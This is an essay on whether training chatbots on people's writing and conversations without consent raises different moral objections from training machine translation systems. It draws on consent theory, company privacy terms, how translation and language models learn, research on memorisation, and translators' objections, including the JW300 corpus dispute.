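# Training AI on people's writing and conversations without consent: do the moral objections differ from those to machine translation?

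## What is being compared, and what would count as a moral difference?

Machine translation software turns text in one language into another, and for most of its recent history it has learned to do this from existing human translations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, which learn from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Both kinds of system depend on text that people wrote for other purposes, and developers took much of it from the web without asking the writers. Few people outside translation and language communities complained about machine translation. Chatbots have drawn wide protest, partly because companies also train them on what users type into them. Unless something about chatbots justifies this difference, people who accepted the earlier practice have no good ground for objecting to the later one.

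### One writer, four texts

Suppose Marta, a beekeeper, writes four things in one week. She publishes a blog post about a hive that died over the winter. She answers a stranger's question about mites on Reddit. She pastes a sentence from a letter to a German supplier into a free online translator. She asks a chatbot whether she can afford to keep the business after her divorce.

Marta's blog post can be used to build both translators and chatbots. Google uses publicly available information to train its AI models and build products "like Google Translate, Gemini Apps, and Cloud AI capabilities", according to its privacy policy of 16 October 2026 (reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms). Marta can add a robots.txt file to her site, which asks automated collectors to leave the content alone. But as Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) note in *Can AI be Consentful?*, the file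 has no legal force, and a company can ignore it.

Her forum comment comes under Reddit's user agreement, which gives the company a licence to use posts for training "AI and machine learning models". *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), an entry on a site that reviews terms of service, records this wording, which does not distinguish translation systems from chatbots. Reddit also receives payment for access to the comments its users wrote. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2025) put Reddit's licensing deal with Google at $60 million a year and a similar one with OpenAI at an estimated $70 million.

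Whether Marta's sentence can be used for training depends on whether she pays for the translation service. The German company DeepL (2024) reserves the right to train its networks on the text that users of its free service enter, the resulting translations and any corrections they make. The terms of the free service also forbid users to enter personal or confidential data, so Marta should have left out the supplier's name. Under its *Privacy Policy*, DeepL does not train on paying subscribers' text. Google makes a similar promise to customers of its Cloud Translation service.

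The conversation about the divorce may also help train a chatbot. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company trains its models on typed chats while a setting called "Keep activity" is on. If Marta turns it off, her future chats stay out of training unless she sends feedback, in which case Google may also use up to 24 hours of the surrounding conversation. Turning it off does not stop Google from using chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Human reviewers read some of the chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if Marta deletes her history.

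Translation companies have trained on users' private input as well as on public text, so a fair comparison pairs public text with public text, and text typed into one service with text typed into another. If we compared a scraped blog post used to train a translator with a confession typed into a chatbot, both the text and the system would differ, and we could not attribute the whole contrast to the chatbot. An argument that succeeds for public text may fail for text typed into a service, and vice versa.

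### What consent does

Moral philosophers treat consent as a power to change what others may do. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone late for a flight who asks to borrow your car. Without your consent, he has a duty not to take it. If you agree, you waive your claim and his duty ends. Taking the car may still be wrong overall, for instance if the trip is trivial and your family needs the car, but he no longer wrongs you as he would have by taking it without your consent. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, extends the point to private information, which others may use once its owner releases them from their duty not to.

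The usual argument for giving people the power to give or refuse consent is that it gives them control over their own lives. Healey thinks this explanation is incomplete. Even if a device physically stopped anyone from acting against a person's will, her relationships would still be defective if the others never treated her refusal as a reason. Healey makes this claim mainly about close relationships, and it is unclear how far it applies to a blogger and a company she has never heard of. If it does apply to them, a perfect technical block on scraping would not give writers everything they want from being asked.

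According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, which deals mostly with medicine, a "yes" has this effect only if the person understands what she is agreeing to, agrees voluntarily, and has the capacity to decide. Philosophers still dispute what determines which actions a given consent permits (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). That dispute matters for text because Marta plainly wanted people to read her blog, but may not have permitted other uses of it.

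Voluntariness causes the most trouble in practice. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, excludes agreement obtained by coercion, undue influence or an unfair bargaining advantage. It is less clear whether consent is voluntary when a person merely has no decent alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a poor patient, who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial, with a rich one whose only hope is a drug with horrible side effects. If lack of alternatives invalidated consent, doctors could not treat the rich patient either, which is absurd. One proposed answer is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removes options. On that test, it matters whether a forum's terms allowed AI training when Marta joined or were changed to allow it after she had posted there for ten years, because only the later change takes away something she had.

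People subject to such terms describe the problem similarly. Interviewees in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) whose work had become training data said they could not refuse without leaving the platform. One of them, Sabrina, insisted that her continued work there did not mean she agreed.

Philosophers also disagree about whether consent must be expressed or whether privately deciding to waive the claim is enough. This matters little for most web text, because a writer cannot have waived, even privately, a claim against a use she knew nothing about. Renzo calls consent defective when someone has inwardly agreed but the other party pays no attention to whether she has. In that case, a duty to explain, apologise or compensate may remain. A blogger who privately welcomed translation research, but whom no developer asked, seems to fit that description.

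### Legal permission, notice and payment

A company can use people's conversations legally without their consent. For users in the EU and the UK, for example, Google gives "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using typed chats to improve its models. It relies on consent only for certain features, including the use of audio and recordings from Gemini's live mode.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer whose code and blog posts had been used in training, drew the same distinction in a December 2022 post, *Machine Learning Consent*. Kaufman separated the question of whether copyright law allows training from the "moral or social question" of whether it is all right to train on someone's work without permission. One reader, Slider, replied that anyone who publishes a blog has already given permission, but conceded that uses the writer never had in mind are "a little bit murky". A code licence alone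 cannot settle how far such permission extends.

Notice is also less than consent, because it only gives people information. Pistilli and Trevelin distinguish clicking "I agree" from the moral weight of real agreement. The gap is easy to see in the case of Maddie, another interviewee in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, who had worked out that her public research blogs were probably training data, but knowing this gave her no say in the matter.

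*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports interviews with creative workers about consent, credit and compensation, three demands that are often made together. Every participant wanted to be paid if a model trained on their work. They disagreed about credit, and some did not want their names attached to a system whose output they could not predict. For personal projects, as opposed to work for an employer, payment might not stop the use from feeling unethical. One employee thought the company could do what it liked with its staff's code, so refusing was not a realistic option. A salary apparently does not give employees back the power to refuse, and a person may also consent freely without asking for anything in return.

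### Opt-in and opt-out

An opt-in rule lets a company use data only if the person says yes, while an opt-out rule lets it use the data unless the person says no. Google uses both in Gemini. It trains its models on typed chats until the user turns a setting off, but on audio and live video only if the user turns a different setting on.

People in medicine have long argued about opt-out rules, chiefly for organ donation. Defenders speak of "presumed consent", and critics call this a fiction because failing to object to something ordinarily isn't agreeing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to answer the criticism. A defender can say that the person would have agreed if asked, which requires evidence of what most people want. Or the defender can stop claiming consent and argue that the benefit to the recipient is so large, and the harm to the dead donor so small,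 that the usual requirement for consent doesn't apply. A company could use either argument to defend an opt-out rule for training data, but the second is more candid if most of its users have never opened the settings page.

Training has a complication that organ donation lacks. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that once a person's data has shaped a model, removing its influence is very hard without retraining the whole system. Opting out late therefore protects a person's future conversations far better than those already used for training.

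### The consistency argument

With these terms in place, the case against the critics of chatbots takes four lines:

1. Developers trained translation systems on people's text without those people's consent.
2. It was permissible for them to do so.
3. Training chatbots on people's text does not differ from this in any way that matters morally.
4. Therefore, it is permissible to train chatbots on people's text without consent.

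The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because like cases should be judged alike. But premise 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that writers never had any claim against a machine's learning from their published sentences, or that they had a claim but the benefits of cheap translation outweighed it. On the first reading, chatbot developers need only show that writers have no claim against them either. On the second, they have to redo the weighing with the benefits and harms of their own systems.

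A fact about chatbots therefore makes a moral difference if it changes whether the writer has a claim, whether she has waived it, or how much it would take to override it. Neither the size of a language model nor the volume of protest does this by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in medicine the need for full consent grows with the risk and impact of an intervention, with how private and controversial it is, and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. It also mentions a case closer to AI training, studies of anonymised health records. The main danger there is a security breach, which few patients could assess, and their individual consent might protect them poorly. The analogy with medicine is loose, since training on a blogger's writing involves no physical contact, but it suggests that the demand for consent comes in degrees.

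Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion, even if it feels uncomfortable. Kaufman comes close to this position by comparing training to the way people learn from one another's work, though he doesn't mention translation.

The argument also works in reverse. A critic who is sure that training chatbots without consent is wrong can keep premise 3 and infer that premise 2 is false, which means that the developers of machine translation wronged people too. This position is consistent, but it commits the critic to condemning how developers built a tool the critic may well use, and to having some view of what those developers owed and to whom.

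A person who rejects premise 3 can defend machine translation and still object to chatbots, but they then have to name a difference between the two that passes the test.

One can also withhold judgment on premise 2. If the only evidence for it is that hardly anyone complained about translation, the reason they didn't complain matters a good deal. Kaufman's impression was that people had mostly paid no attention to training data because the systems "hadn't been very good", and that they began to care once programs could answer questions, complete code and make pictures on request. He was talking about machine learning in general, and his explanation fits translation imperfectly, since many people found online translators useful well before 2022. But if he is even partly right, the lack of complaints is poor evidence of approval. Whether translation training was acceptable would then remain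 an open question, and the case for or against training chatbots would have to be made without relying on it.

Four candidates for a relevant difference come up again and again:

- **Purpose:** a translator carries over what somebody has already said, while a chatbot composes new text on any subject, which may be further from anything the original writers had in mind.
- **Substitution:** a chatbot may take paid or valued work from a much wider range of the people whose writing it learned from.
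- **Benefit:** translation lets people read and speak across languages, and the good that chatbots do may be larger, smaller or differently shared.
- **Privacy:** people tell chatbots things about their health, money and marriages that they would not put on a blog.

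## How do translation systems and chatbots learn from people's text?

The consistency argument starts from the claim that developers trained translation systems on people's text without consent. How far this is true depends on where the text came from.

### Where the translations came from

From the 1990s until the mid-2010s, most research on machine translation was statistical. A program used translations made by people to estimate which words and phrases in one language tend to correspond to which in another. This required a parallel corpus, a collection of texts in which each sentence is paired with its translation.

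Parliaments were an early source of training text for translation systems, because they publish the same debates in several languages. The website *Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* lists European Parliament proceedings among its resources for researchers, and the United Nations issues its proceedings in six languages. Public institutions paid translators to produce these texts as a record for general use, so an objection on the translators' behalf is weaker than most.

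Researchers also searched the web for sites that carry the same page in two languages. *Corpus Support for Machine Translation at LDC* (2006) describes two tools from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data. Bilingual Internet Text Search finds such pages, and Champollion aligns their sentences. Programs of this kind usually pair pages by comparing their addresses, layout and content, then match sentences by length and vocabulary and discard the poor matches. A hotel owner who put up English and German versions of her website could supply training data this way without knowing it.

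Machines translated some of the text these programs find today. According to *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), machines probably produced much of the text that appears online in many languages at once. Such text makes up a large fraction of all web text in less widely used languages.

Film subtitles supplied the everyday speech that parliamentary debates lack. In *OpenSubtitles2016*, Lison and Tiedemann built a collection of 2.6 billion sentences in 60 languages from 3.36 million subtitle files. The files came from a copy of the database of OpenSubtitles.org, a site where users upload subtitles. A film often has several subtitle files in each language, so their program scored the possible pairs of files on factors such as upload date and user ratings. It then matched sentences by time, because if a Spanish line and an English line are on screen during the same seconds,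 one is probably a translation of the other. For English and Spanish alone, this gave about 50 million sentence pairs. Their published workflow has no step for asking the people who typed the subtitles for permission, and the later use of such files for chatbots caused a separate dispute.

Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, describes another source, the translation memory, a database in which an agency stores each sentence with its translation for reuse. Most agency contracts give the rights in the database to the agency or its client, and some large agencies have trained their own translation systems on these databases. The translators did sign contracts, though Yamada argues that they did not recognise their work as material for training a translation system.

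Premise 1 is therefore true of most text from the web, where developers collected pages and subtitles without contacting the people who wrote them. It needs more argument for parliamentary records and agency work, because those translators worked for an employer or under a contract.

### How a statistical system chooses a translation

Suppose Marta's German supplier writes that a delivery is late because of "starker Regen". Call the German phrase f and a possible English translation e. A statistical system looks for the e that is most probable given f. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a patent application by five Google researchers, use Bayes' rule to split this probability into parts that are easier to estimate:

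P(e | f) = P(f | e) × P(e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate translation, so the system can ignore it and choose the e that makes P(f | e) × P(e) largest. P(f | e), called the translation model, comes from the parallel corpus and is the share of cases in which the English phrase corresponds to the German one. P(e) is the probability of the English phrase in English text generally, translated or not.

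To estimate the translation model, the program has to work out which words correspond within each pair of sentences, because nobody has marked them. It could count how often "Regen" goes with "rain" if it had the links between words, but it needs those counts to work out the links. The patent application describes the usual solution, an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. The program starts with rough guesses at the probabilities and uses them to estimate the links in every sentence pair. It then recalculates the probabilities from those links, and repeats both steps until the probabilities barely change.

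The model in the application works mostly word by word. Other systems, such as the open-source Moses that Lison and Tiedemann used, extract longer phrases from the linked words and list them in a "phrase table" with their probabilities. Here is how such a system might handle the supplier's phrase, with invented counts:

| Candidate e | Occurrences in the parallel corpus | Of these, paired with "starker Regen" | P(f given e) | Occurrences per billion words of English | Score |
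|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong rain | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| heavy rain | 200 | 120 | 0.6 | 4,000 | 2,400 |

The literal "strong rain" would score higher on the translation model alone. But "heavy rain" is so much more common in English that its final score is 60 times higher. To translate a whole sentence, the system repeats this calculation for many ways of dividing the German into phrases and ordering the English ones.

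The 4,000 occurrences of "heavy rain" can come from anyone's writing. If Marta used the words in her post about the dead hive and a crawler collected the post, she added one to the count. People who had never translated anything therefore helped build translation systems by writing ordinary English on the web.

### Language models before chatbots

Like the model behind a chatbot, P(e) is a language model, meaning that it gives the probability of a piece of text. Early language models counted n-grams, which are sequences of n words or punctuation marks. To get the probability that "rain" follows "heavy", the program divides the number of times "heavy rain" occurs in the training text by the number of times "heavy" occurs. It multiplies such fractions, one for each word, to get the probability of a sentence. When a sequence never occurs in the training text, the program drops its first word,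 looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty such as 0.4.

This last trick, called "Stupid Backoff", allowed Google to use enormous amounts of text. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a conference paper with the same title as the patent application, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). The models held up to 300 billion n-grams. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* estimates that modern AI in early 2024 was usually trained on several hundred billion to a few trillion tokens. Translation researchers were already working with trillions of tokens fifteen years before ChatGPT, so a difference in scale cannot explain why one practice would be acceptable and the other not.

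Google was also open about where the text came from. Brants and Franz (2006) released *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1*, a set of counts for sequences of up to five words, drawn from about a trillion tokens of publicly accessible web pages. They named machine translation as an expected use. Google Research's announcement, *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006), put the total at 95 billion sentences and included sample entries, such as "ceramics collected by", which occurred 52 times. Google left out sequences that it had seen fewer than 40 times, so a phrase that only one blogger used would not have been included.

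Such models had other uses besides translation. Google Research's *A Billion Words* mentions predictive keyboards, speech recognition and spelling correction.

### From translation to next-word prediction

In the mid-2010s developers began to replace these tables of counts with neural networks. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Yamada traces the main steps. In 2015 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced "attention", which lets a network learn which parts of the source sentence to draw on most as it produces each word of the translation. Google described a neural system for its own translation service in 2016. In 2017 researchers proposed the transformer (the T in GPT), a network built entirely on attention, and showed that it worked well by translating English into German and French.

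A neural translator trains on sentence pairs, as its statistical predecessors did. It goes through each human translation one token at a time and tries to predict the next token. (In these systems a token may be a whole word or a piece of one.) If x is the source sentence and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the human translation, the error that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

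A chatbot's underlying model trains on a continuous text with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, and its loss is

loss = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

A neural translator and a chatbot's model both predict the next token of a text from the earlier ones. Their formulas differ only in that the translator's also includes the sentence being translated.

If Marta's post contains the words "the colony did not survive the winter", the model has to predict "winter" from the words before it during training. If it gives "winter" a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If the probability rises to 0.30, the loss falls to about 1.20. This happens for every token in every document, and the model learns spelling, grammar, facts about bees and much else because they all help it predict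 the next token.

Chatbots grew only partly out of translators' work. Yamada points out that since the first GPT in 2018, the main training material has been text in one language at a time, with no translation attached. But Yamada also reports that developers train multilingual models on paired translations from the web, in collections such as ParaCrawl. *OpenSubtitles2024* (Tiedemann and Luo, 2026) offers an enlarged subtitle collection, with 40 billion tokens in 92 languages and variants, for developing and evaluating both translation systems and multilingual language models.

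Chatbots now translate as well, so one model can serve both uses, which makes it awkward to accept training for translation while rejecting training for chatbots. A writer might be willing to help train a translation system but not a machine that writes blog posts. When a developer trains a single model to do both, the writer cannot express that preference. To respect it, the developer would have to build a separate model or restrict what people may do with the finished one.

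### Training on conversations

A model trained only to predict the next word continues whatever text it is given, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. To make a chatbot, developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on people's judgments of its replies. Willison (2023), in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, pieced together what OpenAI had disclosed about this stage. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the company took prompts that customers had typed into an experimental version and removed personal identifiers. Its labellers wrote example answers and ranked several answers that the system had produced.

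The written answers can serve as more text to predict. Rankings need an extra step. Typically, developers train a second model to give every reply a score r, chosen so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The probability is one half when the scores are equal, and it rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to the other. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down supplies a similar kind of judgment.

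OpenAI also said that ChatGPT improves by "further training on the conversations people have with it", unless the user turns this off. Training on chats can mean either of two methods, which carry quite different risks for the user. The company may use Marta's question about her divorce only as a prompt for comparing replies, in which case a labeller may read it but the model is unlikely to repeat it to anyone. The model could reproduce her words if the company instead feeds in the whole conversation as text to predict. Willison suspected that companies did not use chats as raw text, but admitted to having no real idea.

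Translation companies have used a similar technique for years. Yamada notes that a machine's output paired with a translator's correction is excellent training data because it shows both the error and the remedy. DeepL applies the same principle when it uses corrections from its free service.

### What the systems keep

A statistical translator stores pieces of people's text in readable form. An engineer can open the phrase table and find "heavy rain" next to "starker Regen" and a number. The engineer could, in principle, subtract Marta's post from the counts. But the pieces are short, and the table doesn't record who wrote them or what came before and after.

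Training a neural network leaves statistical information about the text spread across its weights, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains. One can point to the ones and zeros on a disk that make up a particular file, but generally not to the weights that hold a particular blog post. Lemley, a law professor who has represented AI companies in copyright cases, and Cooper, a computer scientist, write that even a model's developers typically don't know exactly what it has retained or where.

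When the model writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, often with some randomness. After "Harry" it may produce "Potter" one time and "Truman" another. Most passages have many plausible continuations, of which the author's is only one. For some passages, however, the model gives the original wording an overwhelming probability at step after step. Researchers call this memorisation, and it means a passage from the training text can reappear in the output.

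Statistical translation systems kept exact fragments of many people's writing but had no practical way to reproduce a whole page. A language model can sometimes reproduce most of a book, even though it contains no readable text.

### How much do models memorise?

The probability that a model will produce a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A model is therefore very unlikely to reproduce a long passage exactly unless it gives nearly every token a probability close to 100%. When it does so for text from its training set, the usual reason is that it has memorised the text.

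Neural translation systems memorise too. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, trained one on 48.2 million English–German sentence pairs and then fed it only the beginnings of English sentences from the training set. They counted a sentence as memorised if the system produced exactly the same translation from the first three quarters or less as from the whole. This happened with 520 of 208,242 sentences, or 0.25%. One of them was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", which the system translated as "Warum in Peru studieren?", leaving out the courses. It gave the same translation when the researchers changed "Spanish" to "University" or "Summer". Most of the memorised examples were stock phrases with poor translations. Raunak and Menezes were concerned with the system's reliability and did not consider the human translators' claims to their sentences.

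A fair test of whether a language model has memorised text has to allow for text that is simply predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had seen in training and 5,000 newer ones it could not have seen, and checked whether it continued them word for word. With continuations of 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the seen passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so almost all of the matches on seen passages must reflect memorisation.

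These averages don't show the enormous differences between works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but practically all of *1984*. About 91% of the first *Harry Potter* novel was in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts when given the preceding text. For *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, the figure was 0.38%.

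A model may also have memorised passages that nobody will ever get out of it. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*: it gave those passages much higher probabilities than passages from a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the novel would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the rest was so improbable that producing it could take several times the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts a second. The 12.3% matters more to an author who worries about being copied, though someone who objects to the company holding the book in any form may care about the 68.5%.

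Commercial chatbots often have filters that block memorised text, but some still gets through. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers extracted near-verbatim text from books using four commercial systems. Most tests yielded 10% of a book or less, but a few yielded nearly the whole book.

Lemley and Cooper mention earlier estimates of memorisation that ranged from 0.1% to 10% of training passages, and explain that the result depends on the model, the text and the method of testing. The figures of 0.25% for the translator and 0.74% for OLMo therefore don't show that chatbots memorise three times as much as translation systems.

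Models are more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in their training data. Marta's blog post exists in only one place, so a model probably won't reproduce it word for word, though nobody could guarantee that. The risk is greater for a much-quoted novelist. Memorisation does less harm to authors in a translator than in a chatbot. A translator reproduces memorised text only when a user types in something close to the original sentence, which usually means the user already has the text, whereas a chatbot can reproduce pages of a book for someone who has never owned a copy.

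The technical part of premise 3 therefore holds up well for the way developers gather text and train on it, but much less well for what people can do with the finished systems:

| | Translation systems | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| **Much the same** | | |
| Copying | Developers copy whole texts in order to train | Developers copy whole texts in order to train |
| Scale | Up to 2 trillion tokens by 2007 | Hundreds of billions to a few trillion tokens in early 2024 |
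| Request to the writers | None for most web text | None for most web text |
| **Different** | | |
| Range of outputs | A version of the text that the user supplies | New text on almost any subject, as well as translations |
| Kind of data | Paired translations, ordinary text in the target language, users' sentences and corrections | Ordinary text of all kinds, some paired translations, users' conversations and ratings |
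| Who uses the result | People who have a text and want it in another language | Anyone with a question or a writing task, often without seeing the sources |

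## Who objected to translation training, and on what grounds?

Some people objected when developers trained translation systems on their work, and a few said so years before ChatGPT appeared. The consistency argument is persuasive largely because people believe nobody minded. Some objected that developers had not asked them or had not paid them. Others had lost control over where a text went, or feared that the finished system would leave them with less work. A remedy for one complaint can leave another unresolved; payment, for example, does little for someone who wanted to refuse.

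### Lanier's proposal to pay translators

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer who wrote *Who Owns the Future?*, repeatedly used translation as an example of data that companies take without paying. In *Digital pioneer, Jaron Lanier, on the dangers of "free" online culture*, an interview for the World Intellectual Property Organization, he told Jewell (2016) that automated translations are "mash-ups of real-life translations". Because news and slang keep changing, companies have to collect fresh examples from the web, by Lanier's account millions of times a day. If the systems need this supply, translators are still doing valuable work, but the companies pay nothing for it and the public sees only a machine that seems to do the job alone. Lanier believed that translators were also losing work to the machine.

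He did not want to shut the systems down. "There is nothing wrong with that system," he told Jewell, and he called it useful. He objected that the translators behind it got nothing. He raised consent more directly in a June 2017 interview for *History Of Our Time*, a series on the American radio network NPR, saying that translation services take examples from translators "without even asking them or telling them it's happening".

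In *The Future of Work*, Lanier suggested estimating how much worse the translations would be without a particular person's data, and using that estimate as a guide to the payment. People could then set their own prices, and those who wanted privacy could set high ones. If the company had to accept a translator's price before using her work, she could in effect refuse by setting it too high, so the scheme would give her some control as well as an income.

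To see what the rule would pay, imagine a system trained on the work of about a million translators (1,048,576, or 2²⁰, keeps the sums simple), each of whom contributed the same amount. Extra data usually helps less the more there is already, so suppose that each doubling of the number of translators adds $50 million a year to the system's value. Twenty doublings make it worth $1 billion a year. If one translator withdraws, the loss is

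$50 million × (log₂ 1,048,576 − log₂ 1,048,575) ≈ $69

Each translator would get about $69 a year. The payments would total $72 million, or 7% of the system's value, even though the system could not exist without the translators. The payments are so small because the rule measures each translator's contribution as if they were the last to join, when the company already has plenty of data. An alternative, which economists call the Shapley value, averages each translator's contribution over all the orders in which people might have joined. Each translator would then get $954, but the payments would use up the whole billion dollars and leave nothing for the engineers.

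People whose data is scarce do better under the rule. Suppose only eight translators work in a small language, and each doubling of their number adds just $5,000 a year to the system's value. The system is then worth $15,000 a year, and losing one translator would reduce that by $963. But Marta would get nothing for adding one to the count of "heavy rain", because no translation would change without her.

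Lanier expected most payments to be negligible, but he hoped that billions of them, for reviews, searches and posts as well as translations, might add up to a basic income. If a billion-dollar system paid a person $69, that person would need to contribute to a great many systems to earn a basic income. Each person's payment would also be hard to calculate, since no company can retrain its system a million times, leaving out a different person each time.

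A translator's file usually records who translated each sentence and when, but developers commonly remove this information before training, as Moorkens (2022) points out in *Ethics and machine translation*. Without it, nobody can measure an individual translator's contribution, even if the parties later agree to pay her a royalty. Removing the names protects translators' privacy when companies share the data, but a company that wanted to pay translators would have to keep those records.

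### Translators and their memories

Professional translators had a more specific grievance about translation memories, in which agencies store translators' sentences for reuse. In 2000, Topping, a writer on the industry, reported that translators thought it ethical to share these memories, while agencies and their customers did not. Moorkens calls this finding quaint, now that some companies collect and resell such data as their business.

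Translators in 2000 were willing to help one another. Moorkens suggests that this goodwill may weaken when the same sentences train a machine, especially among translators who think that better machines are bad for them. They object to the new use, having already accepted that strangers would copy their work.

A translator usually sends the agency her translation memory with the finished text, whether or not a contract says who owns it. The agency then searches the memory for sentences similar to those in the next job and pays less for translating the matches, which Yamada describes as a steady pressure on translators' rates. Later the agency may sell the memory for training, or another company may acquire it by buying the agency. By then the translator has no dealings with the people doing the training, and if her contract gave away her rights, she cannot object as a copyright holder either.

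Moorkens, who was writing before ChatGPT's release, invented two translators to show what can go wrong:

- **Translator A** gives her employer explicit permission to train on her work. The system improves, and the employer moves her to correcting its output and cuts her rate by 30%. It then sells translation services to other companies, including an arms manufacturer.
- **Translator B** opposes machine translation on principle. B hands over a memory that the client says it will use for human translation, and a conglomerate later buys the client and trains on everything it has.

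B's complaint is that B never consented to this use. A is the harder case because she did consent, at least to training. She has lost income and unknowingly helped an industry she may find repugnant, and she would not have learned of either consequence from a consent form that mentioned only "training".

It is unclear whether translators own anything they could withhold. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2024), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, write that many researchers think translators deserve some rights in translation data, particularly for creative work, but that nobody has tested the idea in law. Meanwhile, large organisations accumulate the data through contracts or by custom.

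Yamada (2026) distinguishes four fears among translators: that machines will replace them, that machines will imitate their style, that companies have trained on their work without permission, pay or recognition, and that people will come to see translation as data processing rather than a matter of judgement. Yamada considers the last fear the deepest. Asking translators' permission and paying them would address the complaint about unpaid training, but it would do little to prevent replacement and might even speed it up.

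Yamada also thinks translators can reasonably treat open models, which anyone can download, differently from commercial models that a company keeps to itself. One of his examples of a public-interest model is No Language Left Behind, but Meta built it, so a translator who wants to help humanity and not a corporation can't always tell which she is helping. He recommends contracts with a separate consent clause for AI training, and a collective body to negotiate and distribute payments, like those musicians have.

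Authors also had grounds to object to machine translation. In 2019 the legal scholars Yanisky-Ravid and Martens argued in *From the Myth of Babel to Google Translate* that people who paste copyrighted writing into an online translator unwittingly infringe the author's right to control translations. They worried about bad translations as well as missing permission. They also noted that technology firms profit from free access to authors' material and users' data, but they focused mainly on the system's output, so their article is weak evidence of an early objection to training.

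### JW300: a request and a refusal

In one case a translation project did ask for permission, after it had already used the text. The text came from jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination that publishes in hundreds of languages. Agić and Vulić (2019), in *JW300*, turned it into a parallel corpus of over 300 languages, with about 100,000 sentence pairs for the average pair of languages. Later accounts often call the corpus biblical, but it came mainly from two magazines, *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*

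On a conference poster, Agić and Vulić gave the corpus's licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish". CC-BY-NC-SA is a standard licence that lets people share a work non-commercially if they credit it and pass it on under the same terms. By adding "-ish", they warned that the label was only approximate, but other researchers didn't always heed the warning. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), a paper on a Ghanaian language, described the corpus as "freely available for all non-commercial use".

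The most enthusiastic users of JW300 were in Masakhane, a volunteer network that builds language technology for African languages. Its members put JW300 into a ready-made program that let beginners train a translator for any of 101 African languages. By February 2020 the network had 144 participants and had published results for 28 languages, according to *Masakhane* (2020). The data had a strong religious slant, which *AI4D* (2021) gave as one reason for collecting more varied text.

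As the project grew, Masakhane asked CIPIT, a law centre in Nairobi, to check whether it was entitled to use the text. According to Teresa Hackett of the library organisation EIFL, CIPIT found a notice on the Witnesses' website that expressly prohibited text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Hackett reported that CIPIT then asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf and the Witnesses declined. Kathleen Siminyu, a Masakhane researcher, was sad that the Witnesses had been shown the project's benefits and still gave "a blatant no".

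Masakhane had a strong case for being given permission to use JW300. Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, and for many of them JW300 was one of the few large collections of paired sentences. The researchers were mostly trying to serve speakers of those languages, and a translation system does not compete with a religious magazine. The Witnesses also give their publications away, so they were losing no sales.

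Hackett's account does not give the Witnesses' reasons for the refusal, but they had explained a related policy before the corpus existed. The Watchtower's *Questions From Readers* (2018) told members not to repost the organisation's publications on other websites, even though they were free. It said that opponents had used such copies to lure readers to hostile sites, that businesses had put the material in advertisements and products, and that copies from other sources might have been altered. It also said that if the organisation knowingly let members repost, courts might not help it against the people it did want to stop.

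These reasons all concern control rather than lost income. They apply quite directly to the corpus, which anyone could download as a copy of the articles cut into sentences. They apply less well to a trained translation model, which doesn't republish *The Watchtower*. The Witnesses could have allowed the models and forbidden redistribution of the text. But asking for consent is meaningful only if the owner can refuse for reasons that the person asking finds weak. The researchers also asked only after they had trained their models, which counts against them.

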